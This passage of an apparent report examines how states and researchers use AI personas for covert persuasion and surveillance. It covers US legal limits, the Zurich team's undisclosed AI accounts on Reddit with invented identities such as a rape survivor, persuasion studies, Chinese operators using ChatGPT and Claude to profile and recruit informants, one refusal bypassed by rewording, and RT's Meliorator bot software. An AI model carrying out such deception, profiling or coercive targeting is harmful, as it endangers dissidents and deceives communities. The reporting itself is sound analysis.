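Entrapment is also only a defence to a criminal charge, so it does not help someone who resisted months of pressure from a persona, or an activist whose opinions end up in a police file.

### Watching protest groups

The First Amendment protects speech and association, and Levinson-Waldman notes that a government clearly violates it by punishing people for protected speech. Surveillance alone is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people sued over the Army's monitoring of political activity, saying it had discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected their suit because they had not shown a more specific harm.

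In *United States v. Mayer* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers Arizona held that an investigation that threatens First Amendment rights needs a legitimate law enforcement purpose that outweighs the harm to those rights. An FBI agent had joined a group that campaigned to abolish age-of-consent laws, and a member discussed travelling abroad to have sex with boys. The court found that the FBI had such a purpose.

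A persona like Jason would easily pass this test, but a "college protester" sent into a student group when no crime is suspected should fail, because nothing would weigh against the harm. However, a group can't bring a case about an infiltrator it never discovers, and the Memphis activists were lucky that a court order already applied to them.

Information from such a group could now do more damage than before. 404 Media noted in 2025 that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of hundreds of students, many of whom had protested against Israel's war in Gaza. Levinson-Waldman writes that evidence from a lawsuit brought by academic associations showed that federal departments explicitly sought to punish foreign students for protected speech.

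### The platforms' rules

Facebook bans fake accounts and makes no exception for police. In 2018 it disabled the Bob Smith account and told the Memphis department to stop using others like it. A platform has to find such an account before it can act, and then it can do little more than Facebook did. Its rules are terms of a private contract, and a court won't normally exclude evidence because an officer broke them.

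New York's legislature has considered turning the ban into law through the STOP FAKES Act, which would forbid police to create or operate fake accounts to watch New Yorkers. Zohran Mamdani, then a member of the state assembly, backed the bill in a 2023 article written with S.T.O.P. He has since become the mayor responsible for the department that uses Ntrepid. As S.T.O.P. describes it, the bill would also stop operations like the one in Livonia, which is a lot to give up to protect protest groups. Requiring officers to show a suspected crime before opening an account would protect those groups while blocking fewer such operations.

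### When no officer held the conversation

If the Livonia case goes to trial, the defence can ask Scott what she wrote and why. A defendant whom Overwatch had drawn into a conversation might have no human author to question about the messages it sent.

The Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but this right is of limited help against evidence from an AI persona. Prosecutors can introduce the defendant's messages as the defendant's own statements, and the persona's messages as context. Federal appeals courts have held that output a machine generates by itself is not a witness's statement. The defence could question the officer who set up the persona, and perhaps an engineer from the company, but neither could explain a particular sentence the way a person who had written it could.

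The right to obtain documents is therefore more important. Federal prosecutors must hand over a defendant's recorded statements, items in the government's possession that are material to the defence, and evidence that favours the accused. The full chat log should qualify, since a selection of messages could hide that the persona raised the crime first. The prompts, which are the model's written instructions, may matter just as much. An instruction to keep returning to sex, for example, would be strong evidence of inducement.

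In *Roviaro v. United States* (1957), the government refused to name an informer who was the only other participant in a drug deal, and the Supreme Court held that the defendant was entitled to know the informer's identity. The case is a useful analogy because a persona may also be the only other participant, and its prompts and model version are the nearest things it has to an identity.

The company may hold those records and call them trade secrets, as Pinal County's chief deputy did when an elected supervisor asked about the programme. Criminal Legal News notes that nobody outside knows whether Overwatch's logs are digitally signed to reveal tampering, or whether detectives can leave messages out. Police might also conceal that an AI produced the lead, as a Florida department concealed its use of a device that tracks mobile phones. Running the conversation again would not settle a dispute,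 because a model can answer the same message differently each time and the vendor may have replaced it by then. If the records are lost, *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) generally gives the defendant a constitutional remedy only if the police acted in bad faith.

Courts can still dismiss charges when prosecutors refuse to disclose details of undercover accounts. In *Commonwealth v. Dilworth* (2024), a man facing gun charges in Boston sought the usernames and cartoon avatars of undercover police Snapchat accounts to support a claim that officers were targeting people by race. Prosecutors refused to comply with a court order to disclose them, and the trial judge dismissed the charges. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the dismissal.

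## The University of Zurich's AI accounts on Reddit

Outsiders know almost nothing about how people respond to Massive Blue's personas. The best public evidence on undisclosed AI personas in a real community comes from the University of Zurich. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its researchers ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million users, without telling the users or the moderators. The team did much of what a state would do: it joined a community under false identities, profiled individual members and tried to change their minds. It also measured how often it succeeded, and states do not publish such figures.

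### How the experiment worked

People who post on r/changemyview state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge the opinion in some way. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. Deltas are useful to researchers because each one is the poster's public statement that a particular comment changed their mind.

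The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models lacked, and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
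- **Community Aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies in the Generic and Personalization conditions. For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked comments for harmful content, and an account posted the winning reply after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

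The team also falsely stated in its instructions to the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media published the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) puts the number of accounts at 34 and analyses an archive of 1,532 comments that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments. The archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never wrote twice in the same discussion. The experiment therefore tested single comments and provides little evidence about the long private conversations through which a state might recruit an informant.

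### The invented identities

The CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), a post telling the forum's members about the experiment, gives examples of the personas. One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* also describes an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and used this claim to argue against a "men vs women" view of abuse.

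These lapses were common. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed some identity for their author and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. Personal experience is harder for a reader to check and ruder to question than a professional qualification.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments. They checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, but their categories are broad enough to include fairly harmless claims, such as working in technology. They also report that 93.3% of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, far more than in earlier studies of human comments on the forum. The forum's rules require direct replies to disagree with something, which makes the high rate less surprising.

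The draft describes the profiling but doesn't mention the false life stories. The researchers also did not vary these stories systematically, so nobody can tell from the reported results whether the same argument won more deltas when the account claimed to be a rape survivor. This is the experiment's biggest gap for anyone who wants to know what a false identity adds to AI persuasion.

### The reported success rate

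The draft reports the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Condition | Comments earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

On these figures, the AI comments were three to six times as successful as human ones. The human baseline includes hurried replies of a sentence or two, while each AI comment was the best of 16 and was typically longer than 200 words. But the Personalization condition also did better than 98% of "experts", which the draft defines as users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

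Profiling the posters made no detectable difference to persuasion. The success rate was about one percentage point higher in the Personalization condition than in the Generic one, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Imitating the community's successful comments seems to have made the AI's comments less persuasive, though that condition also used a different model, which could explain the gap.

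The headline rates are probably too high. The team commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478, fewer than half. If stubborn or annoyed posters were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. If none of the deleted posts had led to a delta and deletions were equally common in every condition, the rate for Personalization would fall from 18% to about 8%. The Decoder's totals, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a similar rate of 7.7%. That is still almost three times the human baseline, but the researchers don't say in the draft whether they left deleted posts out of the baseline too.

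Persuasion looks easier on r/changemyview than it is elsewhere, because people go there with an opinion they accept may be flawed, and the community rewards them for admitting that it was. An extremist group punishes the same admission, so a comment that wins a delta on the forum might get its author expelled from a militia's chat. A delta can also mark a small concession, and nobody followed up with the posters a month later to find out what they believed. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, also criticizes the study for not controlling for bots and trolls among the posters.

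Outsiders can't settle these questions, because the researchers withdrew the draft and the released archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to. The AI comments very likely did better than the average human comment on this forum, but it's uncertain how much better, and the figure of six times shouldn't be applied to other communities.

### The moderators, Reddit and the university

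The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer, and told the members on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission for the experiment. They did not oppose research in general, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not consented.

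Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. Reddit banned the accounts. It also stepped up efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

The draft says that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports the university's account, in which the committee received an application in April 2024 for four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee called the one involving online forums "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's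 rules. The researchers informed nobody until afterwards and knowingly broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The committee could not stop them because its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team also switched from the values-based arguments in its application to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it defended publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights and that the risks were minimal. After the public reaction, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The university said this was their own decision. It promised an investigation, but the outcome does not seem to be public. It also said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments of this kind. It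 has never named the researchers.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views. They also said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

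The defence is partly reasonable, but it justifies hiding the AI at most. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* reports the view that deception can sometimes be acceptable in research, and labelling each comment as AI would have changed what the team was measuring. Neither point justifies inventing a rape or guessing a stranger's ethnicity. The team could have studied AI persuasion without doing either, and users' requests for counterarguments did not extend to false testimony.

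The review of comments was also a weak safeguard, since it let through the comment from the invented rape survivor. Anyone who wrote about their own abuse and took comfort from that comment was harmed in a way the researchers could not detect. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants provide a service and are owed information about the risks, even low ones.

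The discovery of the accounts also harmed the community. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were arguing with humans. Survivors of abuse now also have to write for readers who know that some earlier stories were fake. A state that ran similar accounts would risk causing the same harm if they were discovered.

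### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Experiments with volunteers can isolate causes that the Reddit study could not. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the debaters personal details about their opponents. GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. Its advantage was smaller without those details, as Jaidka and Ahmed note. This result is a major reason for the fear that AI will tailor propaganda to each reader, but the estimate was imprecise. Personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by somewhere between 26% and 161%.

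A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found almost no benefit from personalisation. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Giving the model information about the participant, which in some versions included nine demographic and political details, added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect. No version added more than one point.

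The Reddit result is consistent with this, so profiling seems to do little to make an argument more persuasive. It may still help an operator choose whom to approach, as it did for the one seeking informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions. Models told to provide information and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques did worse than the instruction to be persuasive, including deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and discuss personal experience. If the same holds on Reddit, the invented life stories may have contributed less than the arguments around them.

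Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make things up produced more falsehoods and no more persuasion. A model that has to produce many claims seems to run out of true ones.

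An operator could also use a small open-weight model that runs on a laptop instead of one of the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change someone's opinion most, and used it to choose what a small model said. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

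Elections are a harder test of persuasion, because many voters have already chosen a side. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. In the American presidential experiment, more than 2,300 people each had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. Preferences moved by about 10 points in some of the experiments, heise online reported in *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

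Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters, and that talking about policy worked better than talking about personality. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### AI against expert persuaders

Governments already employ skilled persuaders, so the relevant comparison for them is between AI and human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that made this comparison. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their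 careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policies, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many points further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
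| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. No human persuader in the debating experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

AI also did better at getting people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about seven pence more.

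The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This matters for covert use because a persona that sent 300 words in under a second in a private chat would reveal itself as an AI. It would have to write like a human, and would lose the advantage that let the AI beat the debaters. Participants rated the restricted AI as more human, and it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after coaching. No intelligence service could hire such people by the hundred. The limit is also looser on a forum like r/changemyview, where long comments are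 normal and nobody expects an instant reply.

### From a paid survey to an undercover persona

The participants in these experiments were paid, about £12 an hour in the 2026 study, where a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. A stranger on Telegram can ignore the first message or leave after the second. The posters on r/changemyview were unpaid, but they had asked for a debate. No experiment discussed here shows how many people would start talking to a persona they had not invited, and that number may matter more to an operator than the effect of each conversation.

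Most of the participants also knew more than a persona's target would. Those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Hiding the AI might make people less wary, although the studies of conspiracy beliefs found no gain from presenting a chatbot as a human expert. Secrecy may be more useful for joining a community than for persuading its members, since r/changemyview would not have allowed an openly artificial account to post.

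Participants in the 2026 study gave informed consent but were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Researchers can therefore test undisclosed AI on people who have agreed to take part, which undermines part of the Zurich team's defence. However, this method could not have shown the team how an unsuspecting community would react.

The effect of a single conversation also fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A state persona, by contrast, can talk to the same person every day for a year, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make the target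 tired of the subject.

Each participant in the chat experiments also faced only one persuader, with no one else in the conversation. The Zurich team had 34 accounts but almost never used two in the same thread. A state could have five personas agree with one another to sway the undecided. In real communities, other members can also dispute what a persona says, which none of the chat experiments allowed. Coordinated personas would strengthen a covert operation and objections from other members would weaken it, but the experiments can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

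The researchers also asked little of people, who only had to move a slider on housing policy or donate at most £1. Someone whom a persona asks to inform on friends or leave a violent movement may risk their life by agreeing, and so has far stronger reasons to refuse.

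## Chinese security agencies: fake accounts and AI-assisted recruitment

A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to polish internal status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. The reports showed how well the campaigns' false accounts performed, which states rarely reveal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes what the company learned from the user's ChatGPT account, which it has banned.

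### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's first female prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help. Under the draft plan, operators would post negative comments about Takaichi and pose as foreign residents in emails complaining about her views on immigration. They would also stir up anger over living costs and American tariffs, accuse her of far-right leanings, and praise conditions in Inner Mongolia.

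After the refusal, the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. At the end of October, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which OpenAI's investigators found on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes on the themes in the plan. The hashtag's wording was slightly unnatural in Japanese, a mistake that a good language model would probably have caught. A more idiomatic version appeared in November.

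Hardly anyone saw the campaign. By late November, its YouTube videos had at most four views each, its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X typically drew no response. These counts are probably incomplete, since the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts in the first few days, but those accounts had little time to find an audience.

Another of the user's updates covered more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. This low figure is more credible than a claim of high engagement would be.

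Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the allegations completely groundless at a press conference on 27 February 2026, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the hashtag, which is rare enough to show that the user knew about a real campaign, though it doesn't prove that the user worked for the police. The link to law enforcement is stronger because the user also described a website that OpenAI had already connected to Spamouflage, a network that Meta attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

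### Operations against individual dissidents

Many of the user's other operations each aimed to silence one person, so views and shares are a poor measure of them. The status reports mentioned over 100 tactics. To harass the activist Jie Lijian, operators made a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone and posted them in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a wave of false death notices in 2023.

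The operators claimed to have posted abuse aimed at another dissident, Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also said they had created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find a fake. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that several imitations appeared in searches, but could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction. Operators also registered accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, in the names of leading dissidents in case the dissidents themselves wanted to move there.

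The user also described operators who posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not verify this. Someone whose right to stay in a country is uncertain has a strong reason to stop speaking out after such a warning, and may be too frightened to ask the real agency whether it was genuine.

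According to the status reports, some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up. Three of the accounts the user named as targets, including Hui's, were still active on X at the end of November 2025. This is weak evidence that the harassment fails, because investigators can easily check on well-known people who kept posting but may never hear of obscure ones who stopped.

### Human labour and AI

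The user wrote that 300 operators in one province worked on these operations and that other provinces had similar teams. Together they used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The table shows how the work was divided, based on the user's requests and reports.

| Task | Work by people | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the campaign against Takaichi | The user drafted the lines of attack | ChatGPT refused to help |
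| Monitoring, profiling and translation | Not specified | Models running on the operators' own computers |
| Posting | Operators ran the accounts | The same local models helped to create content |
| Complaints to platforms | Operators provoked targets and reported their replies | Some complaints included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence |
| Intimidation | Operators posed as immigration officials, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives | None reported |
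| Internal reports | The user supplied the contents | ChatGPT edited the text |

The user said the local models included DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, banning the ChatGPT account deprived the operation of little more than an editing tool. Nobody outside the operation knows what share of the posts a model wrote, so it is unclear how many of the accounts were AI personas. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, describing the operations as "large scale, resource intensive and sustained." They seem to have added AI to a large workforce without replacing much of it.

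The Chinese state used human posters on a huge scale long before language models existed. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes leaked emails from the propaganda office of one district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained more than 43,000 posts, nearly all by government employees posing as ordinary citizens. The paper estimates that the government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, though this figure is rough because it extrapolates from a single district. Most of the posts praised China or the Party, often in sudden bursts that would draw attention away from a grievance, and they seldom argued with the government's critics.

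The cyber special operations are far more aggressive. Distraction works on a domestic network where censors can also delete the original complaint, but Chinese officials usually can't delete posts on X, which may be one reason they target the people who write them.

Companies have since sold local governments software that assigns tasks to human commenters, hands out talking points and tracks the results. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) finds that most of these systems still depended on human operators as of April 2026. She also notes that staff with good foreign-language skills are scarce, a shortage that language models can relieve.

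### Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters

Poor language matters more in a private conversation than in a batch of comments, because one odd phrase may expose the operator. The clearest known case of AI helping a state target individuals is the search for informants in Syria that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The operator worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted information on Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has interned ethnic minorities on a mass scale. China regards their units in the Syrian army as terrorist groups.

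The operator first extracted messages in bulk from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, without using Claude. Anthropic did not explain how the operator gained access to the WhatsApp groups, but reading a group's messages normally requires an account in the group or help from someone who has one.

Claude then turned the messages into structured records in Chinese. It matched identities across platforms, mapped who knew whom, and picked out people who might have access to the Uyghur units and a reason to talk, such as money troubles, separation from family or disillusionment with the cause. Claude also scored the candidates on how approachable they seemed.

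The approaches lasted several days and included offers of payment for reports on the units. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in and advised the operator on next steps. The operator also had Claude play an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked whether the deception suited the target's psychology as well as their dialect. At the end, Claude formatted the record of the conversations for someone higher up, who Anthropic suspects was a case officer who would manage the target as an informant.

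Although this is the clearest case, it involved little automation. A person chose to pursue each target and remained in the conversation throughout. AI did the work of an analyst, a translator and an adviser, fast enough to keep a live chat going. This use also differs from the persuasion experiments, where a model won people over with many factual claims. Someone who needs money may not need to be persuaded, so finding that person could matter more than anything the persona says.

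Some of the people Claude picked out still had relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could carry out a threat against those relatives. Anthropic did not report that anyone had made such a threat, or that anyone in Syria had agreed to inform.

Claude declined the requests for covert interrogation and large numbers of fake personas, but it still did most of what the operator needed. The purpose of a request for interrogation is obvious, but a request to translate a friendly message into Arabic looks like any innocent translation request unless the model or the company considers the whole conversation. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it named ten private citizens for "control", a category that included coercive questioning.

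Anthropic describes the operation as aligned with the Chinese government because it sought the same information as Chinese state security. Anthropic also judges, but only with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor. That judgement fits the bids and brochures the operator drafted to sell surveillance platforms to government bureaus, which an officer would have little reason to write.

Many governments would look for informants near an armed group they considered a terrorist threat, and AI would help them in the same way. But this operator also located Uyghur businesses in Syria and monitored Uyghur journalists abroad, and counterterrorism is a weak explanation for that.

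Other Chinese users had Claude prepare material that could support similar approaches. One operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each file had a place for a *zhuashou*, or "grab handle", something officials could use as leverage over the person. Anthropic found that an intelligence unit on religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to one office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing its targets. Lower costs could still lead to files on more minor figures, since an office that can produce thousands a month has less reason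 to leave them out.

### The GoLaxy documents

The evidence on GoLaxy, a company in Beijing, consists mainly of the company's internal documents, whereas Anthropic could observe an operator at work. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former government technologist at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 leaked pages in Chinese, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, made them public that August.

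The documents describe a system that collects millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to create personas. Each persona could be tailored to one target and adapt to that person's replies. GoLaxy calls the product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The company publicly advertises only data gathering and public sentiment analysis, according to a New York Times article reposted by the AI Incident Database.

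The files also contain profiles of at least 117 Republican members of Congress, 2,000 American public figures and thousands of right-wing influencers. The profiles do not show that a persona contacted any of these people. Plenty of information about members of Congress is public, and a company might compile it just to impress a customer.

GoLaxy denied everything when the Times asked about the documents. The Record reported that pages began disappearing from the company's website at about the same time, including a whole section on its relationships with government. The deletions suggest that the company wanted to hide its customers, but they aren't evidence of whether the personas worked.

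It is also uncertain who GoLaxy's customers are. Benson and Goldstein write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) that the company "claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions". Outsiders can't easily check such claims because, according to Ohlberg, Chinese military and intelligence units, unlike local governments, do not usually publish the details of what they buy. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, but there is no public confirmation that the government directly controls it, according to Defense One (2025).

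Goldstein and Benson were more confident, writing in an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already carrying out AI influence operations. They say it ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. But Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. She also reports that fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing.

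Ohlberg's assessment is more convincing because it draws on what the accounts did. GoLaxy probably had some working accounts and an ambitious plan for better ones. The plan still matters as evidence of what Chinese firms expect officials to buy, and the technology has advanced since the leak. Groups in China have used AI agents to run fake accounts, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting.

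### Invented Americans in the debate over data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably belonged to another Chinese company, a private technology firm working for provincial governments. The operators wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. The comments blamed the data centres that run AI for raising household electricity costs. Accounts on X posted them alongside links to real news articles.

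The same operators also created personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They used these personas to write to a YouTuber, urging him to get a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's "dark side". OpenAI thought this tactic was new. It is closer to infiltration than the comments on electricity, because the operators posed as members of the YouTuber's audience and tried to get someone else to deliver their message. If it had worked, viewers would have heard a real person's opinions, with no fake account to detect.

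The operators asked ChatGPT to edit an internal document about Facebook that recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives and a mix of lifestyle posts and commentary. But OpenAI found little authentic engagement and no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts, though it did not publish view counts for the data-centre posts. It placed a related campaign about tariffs and technology in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest, but did not rate the data-centre campaign separately.

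The Chinese embassy in Washington said that it was not familiar with the research and that "we firmly oppose any groundless attacks or smears against China", according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026). The embassy added that Beijing was working to make AI a force for good. Its reply, like GCHQ's statement about its own online deception, did not address the specific evidence.

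OpenAI also has an interest in this debate, because it depends on data centres and benefits if opponents of them look like dupes of a foreign government. Its finding that the operation had almost no effect is more credible because a larger threat would have served the company better. The finding also gives no grounds for suspecting Americans who oppose data centres. The operators borrowed an existing complaint and took their material on electricity prices from a legitimate regional newspaper.

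## Account networks run by AI agents and the firms that sell them

The Chinese campaigns needed hundreds of people to run their accounts, but affiliates of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had already automated much of that work. On 9 July 2024, American, Dutch and Canadian agencies exposed the affiliates' program, Meliorator, which RT had been able to use since 2022 to create and run fake accounts on X.

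### Meliorator

The FBI's joint advisory *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) describes how the software worked. Operators used a control panel, where they picked a type of persona under a tab called "souls". The software filled in anything they had left blank, including the persona's location, politics and life story, and registered the account on X. Under "thoughts", operators chose actions for one persona or a whole group, such as liking, reposting or commenting on other people's posts.

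Accounts with complete profiles did most of the posting, and those with almost empty profiles mainly liked existing posts. A third group, which looked the most genuine, gained followers by being constantly active and repeating disinformation from both bots and real users.

RT's Twitter bot network had at least 968 accounts, according to court documents cited in Risky Business' *US takes down RT’s Twitter bot farm* (2024). Many posed as Americans' accounts, as the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* noted, but the operators also spread disinformation to and about Ukraine, Israel and four EU countries. American authorities seized two domains and searched almost a thousand accounts, The Record reported.

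Meliorator clearly automated inventing people, registering their accounts and coordinating their activity, but those accounts may not have been AI personas. The agencies called the software "AI-enhanced", but the only specific use of AI they described was making profile pictures. They said it could fit a message's topic and framing to the type of persona, without saying that a language model wrote the message. The network also dates from early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT.

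Meliorator could answer direct messages but generally didn't, because a conversation would have required replies in real time. This made it nearly useless for infiltration, since it could not befriend the people in the public threads it could fill with agreement. Current language models can reply in real time, so developers would have less reason to keep a new version of the software out of conversations.

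### The agent campaigns of 2026

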